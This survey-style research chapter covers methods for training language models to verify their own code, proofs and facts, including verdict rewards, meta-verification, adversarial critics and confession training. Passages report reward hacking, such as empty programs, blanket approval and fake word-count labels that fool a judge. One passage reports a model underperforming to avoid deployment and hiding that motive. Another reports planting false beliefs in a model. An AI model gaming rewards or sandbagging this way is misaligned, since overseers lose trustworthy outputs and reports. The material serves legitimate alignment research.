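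*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison of computation by giving both methods eight outputs per programming problem. Ordinary training used all eight for programs, while the paper's method used four for programs and four for verdicts. Both runs started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the model with verdict training solved more problems with a single program. It led by 2.9 percentage points on one version of LiveCodeBench, 2.7 on another (fewer than four of 131 problems) and 8.7 on CodeContests (about 14 of 165). The verdict training therefore more than made up for halving the number of programs the model wrote per problem in training.

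### Comparing two answers

The verdicts in V1 are comparisons between two answers. A model that scores its answers one at a time has no fixed scale, and it tends to give high marks to anything plausible. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, an untrained model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 programs, although only four were correct. Reading two programs side by side makes their differences easier to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 real software issues and chose one without running any code. Its first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, the patch with the highest individual score resolved 28.3%, and the winner of a tournament of paired comparisons resolved 33.3%.

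In training, the model reads two of its own programs, A and B, and rates each from 1 to 10. The researchers rescale the ratings to values $v_A$ and $v_B$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a program that passes all the tests and 0 for any other, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big).$$

The model therefore earns a reward for a rating only if the rating is within 0.2 of the truth. If it rates a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, it earns 0.9, but if it rates the wrong one 0.5, it earns 0.45.

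The threshold is there because training collapsed without it. The model learned to rate every program 0.5, which earned half the reward every time. A model that can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones would earn the same average by guessing 0 or 1, so the reward gives it no incentive to choose either, and a verifier that rates everything 0.5 is useless. With the threshold, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing.

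In the second collapse, the solver began to produce empty or trivially wrong programs. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which the same model writes the programs and rates them.

1. On a hard problem, all four programs are wrong, so the solver gets no training signal.
2. The verifier receives a pair of these wrong programs. If they look plausible, it has to find their faults. If they are empty, it can safely rate both 0 and earn the full reward.
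3. Training raises the combined reward for solving and rating. Emptier programs cost nothing on problems that the solver was failing anyway, and they make the ratings more accurate.
4. As the empty programs spread to other problems, fewer groups contain a success. The solver then has less to learn from, while the verifier's reward looks excellent.

The third step is the least certain. Rewarding a rating normally reinforces only the words of that rating, not the programs it refers to, so the damage must pass through the weights that both tasks share. Singh and colleagues don't trace how this happens. They had also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that penalty might have slowed the decline.

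They stopped the loop by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. A solver that writes only empty programs then produces no training pairs, so the model earns neither the rating reward nor the solving reward. Some incentive to write empty programs remains, because they are also easy to rate when paired with a correct one. The rule also means that the verifier is never trained on pairs of wrong programs, which are common on the hardest problems. This matters more for deciding whether any of several programs is good enough than for choosing the best one.

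The trained model chose among 16 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and picked a correct one for 53.9% of the problems. Singh and colleagues trained another model in the same way to rate one program at a time, and it reached 47.4%.

### Verdict training in a large model

Most of these models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, but the Chinese company Meituan used verdict training in LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, which has 560 billion. When the model's progress at solving problems stalls, the developers switch to a phase in which it judges its own recent attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases. They also tie the weight of the verdict reward to the quality of the attempts, to discourage degenerate shortcuts. V1's rule about pairs is a similar precaution, since both reduce the reward for judging worthless answers.

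LongCat's developers report that the verdict phase sped up training and improved the model's solutions, but they give no figures for a run without it. This is evidence that a company found the method practical at full scale, but not of how much the method contributed. The evidence is also not fully independent, because several members of Chen's team worked at Meituan too.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

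In all these experiments, the answer key still determines the solver's reward. Dash and colleagues removed it from the reward in Soft-SVeRL, which they tested on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model turns each instruction into a checklist. The model in training writes a response, then judges whether the response satisfies each item, and its reward is the share of items it marks as satisfied.

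With no safeguards, the model drifted towards saying yes to everything. Its reward rose, but its score on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues blame both the incentive to be lenient and the blind spots that the judge shares with the writer.

A separate experiment points to such shared blind spots. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than the others', even after the analysis adjusted for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of comparable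 errors of its own.

In another run, Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. After 200 steps, the solver scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. Because the judge was frozen, training couldn't make it more lenient, and the score didn't collapse, but the judge was too weak to improve the solver.

The fix has three parts. The model judges each item several times, so a single careless "yes" matters less. It also trains as a judge, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, which are labeled "yes" if at least 75% of the votes approve and "no" if at most 37.5% do. Finally, a penalty makes the model less likely to say "yes" on items from responses that failed some part of the checklist.

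| Version of Soft-SVeRL after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Known labels, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Known labels, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| The same, with the model's recent responses added | 76.3% |
| The same, with 8 votes | 77.0% |

The full method gained about 3 points. Training with a larger outside judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the same starting model to 84.0% after 200 steps, a much larger gain, though the runs differ in length. The safeguards also fail when the judge wrongly approves every item of a bad response. The method then counts the response as a success, does not penalize it, and adds its items to the training data with the label "yes". Only the examples with known labels can correct such a shared mistake.

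### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict of "wrong" on a two-page solution doesn't tell the reader where the error is, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as finding the faulty step. Chen and colleagues' labels for mathematical solutions depend only on the final result, so a model that calls a solution wrong because of an invalid step loses the reward if the final number is right.

A verdict also can't be checked on its own. A reader who doubts a bare "the program is wrong" has to examine the whole program or trust the model's record on problems with an answer key, and that record may not carry over to harder problems. With the knapsack test "limit 9, expect 9", the reader can check the expected value by adding up the items.

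The model's own majority answer could replace the answer key during training, but only if its errors are scattered. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the overall direction of training unchanged, because scattered errors cancel out across many problems. Errors that point the same way add up, so if a widely held misconception repeatedly produced the same wrong label, the model would learn to approve its own misconception.

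## Training experiments that reward a written account of the fault

A model can't test a proof or a biography by running it, so it has to explain in words what is wrong. Researchers have used human ratings, a second model, a reference solution and outside checks of individual claims to tell real faults from invented ones. One model trained with a reward for self-criticism reached gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics, but nobody has measured how much that reward contributed, and a later system reached the same level without it.

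### Real faults and invented ones

OpenAI ran into the problem of invented faults when it trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to review code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. The contractors then ranked written critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict the rankings and supplied the reward. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code, where nobody knew the faults in advance, did much worse.

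CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. But longer critiques, which caught more bugs, also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by sampling many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted human rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training other models. Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

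Recent models still raise false alarms. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts check 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics, then asked models to review the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected valid proofs in 95 cases. In 94 of them it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error.

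In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed with the experts' analysis for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason, and a reward based only on the verdict would have been given for those too.

### A second check on the reported faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its proof-writing model. They began with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. A model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0.

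The researchers then trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes a fault report and ends with a score of its own. If the experts gave the proof a score of $s$ and the verifier gives it $s'$, then a report in the right format earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s| .$$

This reward depends only on the final number in the report. Suppose a proof claims that taking the densest item first always gives the best knapsack load, and the experts score it 0. A verifier that also scores it 0 earns the full reward whether its report identifies a real fault, that the method ignores leftover space, or a false one, that the method can exceed the weight limit. A solver that uses the second report to revise its proof will try to correct an error the proof doesn't contain.

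Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with what they call meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's reports on whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give the same grades. The verifier's reward for a properly formatted report then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the two parts are multiplied, a correct score with an entirely invented fault earns nothing.

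The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that gave these grades had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise may reflect reports that match what it grades highly without being better. Experts' grades for reports from before and after the training would have been stronger evidence.

Kong and colleagues compared the two rewards more directly by training a 35-billion-parameter model to review proofs. Their meta-verifier could compare each report with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, so it didn't have to determine unaided whether a fault was real. The table shows how the model's verdicts changed as the researchers added each part of the method.

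| Training of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the explanation | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| The same, with more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| The same, accepting a proof only if eight checks all accept it | 79.4% | 85.0% |

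Rewarding the explanation raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 points, which is fewer than five proofs in a test set of 94. The choice of training examples had a larger effect. Most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed, and training on more of them made the verifier reject too many valid proofs. The researchers then used the experts' corrections to repair flawed proofs and added these as valid examples, which raised acceptance of valid proofs by almost 25 points. Similarly, Zouak and colleagues had trained their model only on false conjectures, and it then tried to refute true theorems.

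### A solver that criticises its own proof

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier's scores as the reward for a solver. When they asked the solver to write a proof and review it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-review part of the reward. After each proof, the solver has to append a fault report and a score in the verifier's format. Leaving out a factor for correct formatting, the reward is

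$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the solver's own score is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ grades the solver's report.

| What the solver writes | For the proof | For the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proof, judged right | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
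| Right proof, judged fatally flawed | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Proof with a small gap, gap reported and scored 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Wrong proof, real flaw reported | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Wrong proof, scored 0 for an invented flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong proof, judged right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the table are based on the assumption that the meta-verifier gives every honest report full marks. Under that assumption, a solver that has failed to find a proof scores higher by admitting it than by claiming the proof is correct. It also has no reason to fail on purpose, because a correct proof scores at least 0.76 even with a bad report, while an incorrect one scores at most 0.24. The best strategy is to find and fix faults before finishing the answer, which is what the researchers wanted.

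The weights also determine when the solver should express doubt. If a proof has a chance $p$ of being right and is otherwise fatally flawed, judging it right earns $p$ on average, while judging it wrong earns $0.76p + 0.24(1-p)$, provided the solver can name the flaw. Judging it right therefore earns more only when $p$ exceeds one half. This is a more sensible threshold than the one in FABSVer, where the verdict "right" earns more once the chance exceeds one in three.

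The solver still has a weaker incentive to write bad proofs, because an obvious flaw is easier to describe than a subtle one. Suppose a serious attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, and the solver's report on a failed attempt would get half marks. The solver would earn about 0.18 on average by making the attempt and reporting that the proof is wrong, but 0.24 by deliberately writing a broken proof and reporting the flaw accurately. Such proofs would resemble the empty programs that Singh and colleagues saw in V1, but Shao and colleagues don't report a similar collapse.

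In all these cases, "right" means the verifier accepts the proof. If the verifier misses a flaw that the solver also misses, the wrong proof earns the full 1.00. The two are likely to miss some of the same flaws, because each round of solver training starts from the verifier's weights.

### Labels for proofs that no expert has read

As the solver improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the verifier needs new examples to learn to catch them. Expert labels for these examples would be slow and expensive to collect, so Shao and colleagues replaced them with repeated checks. The verifier writes many independent reports on each new proof. If a report claims a fault, the meta-verifier assesses the claim several times, and the claim is accepted if most of the assessments confirm it.

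The label depends on the reports that give the proof its lowest score. If enough of those reports hold up when checked, the proof gets that score. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't give a figure.

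The procedure works if the verifier finds a flaw some of the time. If each report has a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that 16 independent reports all miss it is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. But if the verifier never recognises a flaw, the proof enters the training data with a label of 1. Soft-SVeRL has the same weakness.

### Results in mathematics competitions

For hard problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts by writing 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. It revises the best proofs using reviews that found faults, and repeats this until one proof passes all 64 reviews, up to a limit of 16 times. A single trained model writes both the proofs and the reviews, so this is self-verification in the strict sense.

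| Test | Who scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | human experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | human experts | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | human experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 |
| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | the system's own verifier | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category |
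| 31 problems proposed for the IMO 2024 | the system's own verifier | scores rose with up to seven revisions |

The first three results are stronger evidence than the comparison with rival models, because the grader in that comparison was a verifier of the same family as the one DeepSeek trained its solver to satisfy. The solver should do well with such a grader, and its rivals had no such training. The human experts also found that when the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. This is direct evidence of self-verification, but it covers only a handful of problems.

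Shao and colleagues published no comparison with a solver trained without the self-review reward, so their results don't isolate its effect. The best available clue comes from NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which largely copied DeepSeek's reward but set the weight of the self-review to zero. The resulting system scored 30 of 42 points at the IMO 2026 under official grading, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, so a reward for self-review is not necessary for this level of performance. But the system still depended on checking. It combined three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model, one of which had learned by imitation from about 415,000 examples, more than half of them reviews of proofs.

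Moshkov and colleagues also measured how well the three versions judged 300 proofs from their development problems. Each version judged every proof eight times. The researchers used a jury of three models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to decide which proofs were right.

| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, all 8 judgements must accept | 31.6% | 22.8% |
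| After reinforcement learning on proof writing, all 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After imitation of proofs and reviews, all 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only proofs made the model a much stricter judge, but it then rejected most correct proofs too. Moshkov and colleagues tolerated this because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, whereas a wrongly accepted one ends the search. The two trained versions also made partly different mistakes. On its own, the imitation-trained version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-trained version rejected six of them.

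The remaining errors were harder to remove. Of the 25 proofs that the strictest panel accepted, one was worthless because a simple counterexample refuted its main claim. The three versions had given it full marks in all 24 of their judgements. At the competition, the system's judges and the outside jury both gave the six submissions about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The difference came from two problems on which the graders awarded only one point each. Models from several companies can therefore make the same mistake about a proof.

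*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a system trained with rewards from DeepSeek's verifier, DeepSeekMath-V2, which reads the whole solution and returns a 0 or a 1. When the attempts at a problem average below 0.5, the failed ones become exercises in finding and repairing the gap. These exercises make up about a fifth of later training batches. A model trained this way can inherit any blind spot in DeepSeek's verifier.

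### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

DeepSeek's method needs mathematicians to grade both proofs and reviews. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, avoid this by using a reference solution in a new way. A model that can't find the flaw in its own attempt can often find it when the correct solution is beside it, because it only has to compare the two. The researchers use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each word of its report towards the teacher's. A second reward, for correct verdicts, is added:

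$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{report}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}},$$

where the first term measures how far the student's reports differ from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of the verdicts. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that the model solved in less than 20% of attempts. The solver wrote an answer, and the verifier either accepted it or explained what was wrong so that the solver could revise it, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that the model could sometimes solve, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, accuracy was 5.5% with the trained verifier, about twice the accuracy with the untrained one. The gains were larger on science questions. In the hardest group of these,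 accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

Better verdicts could explain much of this, even if the reports were no better. When an untrained verifier accepts a wrong answer, the process ends, while a stricter one gives the solver another try. Wu and Raghunathan separated the two effects by replacing the verifiers' verdicts with correct ones and varying only the reports. On the easier group of mathematics problems, reports from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong. Reports from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. Training therefore improved the reports, but by less than the overall results might suggest.

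Other ways of training the verifier did worse in the same set-up. Rewarding only the verdicts helped slightly, and training it to imitate the teacher's reports didn't help at all. In the researchers' view, imitation failed because a student trained on the teacher's text never practises continuing from its own. They also tried a meta-verifier, which had little effect. But they used GPT-5.2 because they had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and they were training a far smaller model, so the result is weak evidence about meta-verification at DeepSeek's scale.

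The trained verifier also helped train the solver. Wu and Raghunathan started with a solver that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve, then let it revise its answers using the verifier's reports and rewarded it for a correct final answer. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing ordinary training for the same amount gave no gain.

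Most of that improvement came from practice at revision. Across both groups, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with reports from the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the solver used its own untrained criticism. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy reached 43.3% with the trained verifier's reports and 39.4% with the solver's own criticism.

The method depends on reference solutions during training, as test-writing methods usually do. A teacher that compares a proof with the reference may also report a different but valid approach as a fault, a weakness that runnable tests don't have. Wu and Raghunathan measured success by final answers, so their results don't show how often this happens.

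### One claim at a time

A biography may contain thirty factual claims, and checking all of them for every training attempt takes a lot of resources. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to name the claim most likely to be false, and an outside validator checks only that claim. If it is false, the critic earns 1 and the solver, the model that wrote the biography, earns 0. If it is true, the solver earns 1 and the critic earns 0.

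The reasoning behind this is that an answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If $R(c)$ is 1 when the answer meets requirement $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$R_{\text{all}} = \min_{c} R(c).$$

A real critic sometimes names a true claim and misses a false one, so the solver is rewarded for a flawed answer. One check would work as well as thirty only if the critic always found the minimum.

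The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and used FactScore, a program that compares claims with Wikipedia, as the validator. The share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Because FactScore also produced the final scores, the model may have learned some of its quirks, although the other method had the same advantage.

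Two variations on a smaller model show that the method needs a reliable validator and a critic that keeps learning. When the validator gave random answers, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model. When the critic stayed fixed, accuracy reached 82.5%, compared with 81.7% for the full method, but only because the solver learned to write less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while those from the full method averaged 21.6. A score that measures only the share of claims that are correct can miss a drop in the number of correct facts.

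The method also works on code, where the critic proposes a test. With a fixed critic, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over training, as the solver learned to avoid the faults that critic tested for. When the critic kept learning too, the share stayed above 39%. The solver trained with the learning critic scored 93.3% on HumanEval, compared with 92.1% for the one trained with the fixed critic, a difference of two problems.

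RLAC can use any fault that an outside check can confirm or rule out. The method therefore suits encyclopedic facts and program behaviour. A gap in an original proof is harder to use, because the checker would again have to be a mathematician or a model.

### An honest report with its own reward

OpenAI's confession training, introduced in December 2025, targets answers that a model knows, or could easily tell, are bad. After answering, the model is asked for a confession, in which it lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its answer did so, and notes any doubts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the answer's reward, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. DeepSeek's solver also loses no reward on its proof by reporting a flaw. But a single combined reward trains its proof and report together,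 which encourages the solver to repair the flaw first, whereas a confession comes too late to improve the answer.

The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it in the confession too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose an honest program has a 10% chance of passing a task's tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A lie in the confession may also fool the judge half the time. But the model can instead point to the trick, and if the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average.

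One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length, and the judge became worse at noticing violations as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100% on answers that broke the rules, because the judge could easily confirm a violation once the model had pointed it out.

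Barak and colleagues then used tests of several kinds of misbehaviour to compare the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail a specific objective. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved. One test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, had the opposite result. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

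A related method can make a model's answers less accurate. In 2026 experiments, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained a model to imitate conversations in which it lied about a fact half the time and then truthfully said whether it had lied. The model afterwards made more factual mistakes on similar questions, possibly in part because it had imitated the lies. Confession training avoids that risk by rewarding reports on whatever answers the model gives.

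The argument for honesty is much weaker when the model reports that nothing is wrong. A judge can confirm an admission by looking at one fault, but it can confirm a clean report only by checking the entire answer, which is the task that made the confession necessary. A model may also give a clean report because it believes its own wrong answer. Barak and colleagues found that failures to confess were more common when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. An honesty reward can bring out what the model knows about its answer, but the model doesn't know about a mistake that its answer and its report share.

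## Experiments on rewards and checks that are themselves wrong

When a model's answer and its check share a mistake, the mistake is hard to study because the model can't detect it in either. Researchers have therefore built checks with known faults, or compared existing checks with correct solutions. Wrong checks did the most harm when they came from the model being trained and rejected right answers in favour of that model's own mistake. A fixed test suite that accepted some wrong programs did little measurable harm to small models.

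### Tests written after the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a model's own faulty program worsens the tests the model writes next. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for Python tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one.

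The difference came mainly from the expected outputs. Models that had seen the code were often at least as likely to choose inputs that exposed the fault as models that hadn't, but they were more likely to expect the wrong result, as in the knapsack test "limit 9, expect 8". The number of tests and the share of code they ran didn't explain the gap, and asking the models to reason step by step or review their tests didn't close it. When the models could see the program, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points, which suggests that they relied on the program to decide what was correct.

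The tests were "independent" only in that the model couldn't see the code when it wrote them. The same model wrote the code and the tests, so it could still misread the task both times, and even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Training is another possible remedy. In TCS, Xu and colleagues let the test writer read the program but gave it no reward for a test that copied the program's mistake. Konstantinou and colleagues tested models without that training.

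### A false belief in the answer key

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied what happens when such a mistake enters the training reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, until it usually read "at most n" as "fewer than n". Asked how many of the prices 4, 7, 7 and 9 are at most 7, a model with this belief answers 1 instead of 3. The researchers then had the model train on its own tasks in repeated rounds:

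1. The model writes tasks, each with a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and an input.
2. A computer runs a program on the input, and the result becomes the answer key.
3. The model answers each task eight times, seeing only the specification and the input.
4. The researchers keep the tasks on which one to seven answers match the key, and fine-tune the model on matching answers.

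In some runs, the answer key came from the model's own program. In others, it came from a new program that the original model, from before the researchers planted the belief, wrote from the same specification. Control runs excluded tasks about the planted beliefs.

The table shows the share of correct answers after three rounds, on new tasks where the misreading gives the wrong result. The researchers planted the belief with many examples (strong) or few (weak) and trained each version twice.

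| Planting | Before | Key from the model's own code | Control | Key from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, run 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong, run 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak, run 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak, run 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

In the rounds that Chauhan and colleagues audited, the model's own program gave the answer that follows from the misreading on all 1,302 "at most" tasks they could check, so running the code couldn't reveal the mistake. They point out that their setup nearly guaranteed this, because they had also taught the model to write programs with the error. Sol-Ver trains on agreement between a model's programs and tests, so it could preserve an error in the same way, whereas CURE's trusted tests could contradict it.

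Running code did correct errors about what code does. The original model usually answered that Python rounds 54.5 to 55 instead of 54. After three rounds of predicting what programs print, with the real output as the answer key, this error fell from about 61% of answers to 4% on the test items. Running code can't settle what a phrase like "at most" means in a specification, because the output only shows what the program does.

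### Three gates between a belief and its correction

A correct key helps only if the right tasks reach training. Chauhan and colleagues describe three gates that a task must pass to correct a belief directly. Let $y^*$ be the true answer, $b$ the answer that the false belief predicts, $\kappa$ the key, and $h$ the number of the model's eight answers that match the key. A correction towards the truth requires

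$$b \neq y^*, \qquad \kappa = y^*, \qquad 1 \le h \le 7.$$

The generation gate, $b \neq y^*$, requires a task whose answer depends on the belief. Prices of 4, 5 and 9 with a limit of 7 fail this gate because two of them count under either reading. The key gate requires a key that contradicts the belief, and the key must also be correct if the correction is towards the truth. The passage gate requires the model to produce the key's answer sometimes but not always.

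In one run, the model wrote 461 "at most" tasks in the first round. The original model's program gave the correct answer key for 88% of the tasks the researchers could check, but only nine tasks reached training because the model rarely answered correctly. As the belief weakened, the number of tasks reaching training rose to 38, then 76, then 114. By the sixth round, the model answered 88% of the test items correctly.

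The passage gate prevented almost all correction of another planted belief. The researchers had taught the model to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, which it did in at least 99% of its answers. The answer key was right on 395 of 428 tasks, but only one task entered training in the first round. After six rounds, the model still made the error in 96% of its answers, down from 100%. GRPO would have the same problem, since a group in which every answer fails gives it no training signal.

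The number of tasks that passed the gates didn't predict how quickly a belief would change, and the researchers don't know why. The run that began with the fewest usable "at most" tasks improved the most. In another run, the error of counting from zero began to weaken after only eight relevant tasks had entered training, and later fell to 61%.

### New wrong rules

The corrected model also began to make a mistake it had rarely made before. If a list doesn't contain the limit, "fewer than n" and "at most n" give the same count, so the old belief caused no errors on such lists. After training with the original model's key, the model often counted the nearest value above the limit as well. One answer listed "4, 5, 9, 6, 13, 9, and 17" as the prices that were at most 16. The share of answers on such lists that were too high rose from 1% to 7% before training to 18% to 38% after three rounds.

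In the run that reached 88% on the original problem, the model got worse on the 50 lists without the limit. Its most likely answer was right on 37 of them before training and on 23 after six rounds, a drop that testing only for the original error would not have shown.

One possible cause is the choice of tasks. Only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks used a list without the limit, so nearly every correction was to count the values equal to the limit too. The rule "count up to the nearest value at or above the limit" fits those examples equally well. Another possible cause is that the filter checked only final answers. Of the 840 training solutions the researchers could analyse, 95 included a value above the limit but still reached the right number. Chauhan and colleagues can't tell how much each cause contributed, or how much came from their planting examples, whose lists always included the limit.

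They tried to obtain the missing cases by asking the model for lists without the limit. The model wrote no such lists in the 2,061 tasks they could check. It often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count." That clause makes the old misreading correct, so even a program from a model without the belief returns the same answer. The original model produced the requested lists in 27% of its tasks, which suggests that planting the belief caused the failure, although the original model often rewrote the specification too.

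These results come from one small model, two planted misreadings and a few runs. The improvement on "at most" appeared in all four runs, but its size varied widely. The gains are also an upper limit on what a second opinion could achieve, because the researchers knew that the model that wrote the key was free of the misreading, and nobody would know that outside an experiment. Even the original model counted from zero on 5% to 34% of the "k-th smallest" tasks when it wrote the key.

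### Agreement on a wrong answer in search

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, saw shared mistakes grow without planting any. They studied a system for training search agents in which a proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and a solver looks for the answer by searching. The proposer's answer serves as the key. If $k$ of the solver's five answers match it, the proposer earns

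$$R = \frac{5-k}{4} \quad \text{for } 1 \le k \le 4,$$

and nothing if none or all of them match. The reward favours questions that are hard but solvable. But a wrong key that one of the five answers happens to share also earns the full 1.

The researchers saved the questions, keys and answers, and later had GPT-6 Astra check them against the source documents. In the first round, the key and the solver gave the same wrong answer in 0.4% of cases for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for a 9-billion-parameter one. By the third round, these rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%. The system's own measure of agreement had also risen, so training appeared to be going well. GPT-6 Astra may have missed errors that it shares with the smaller models, and it left unsupported cases unresolved.

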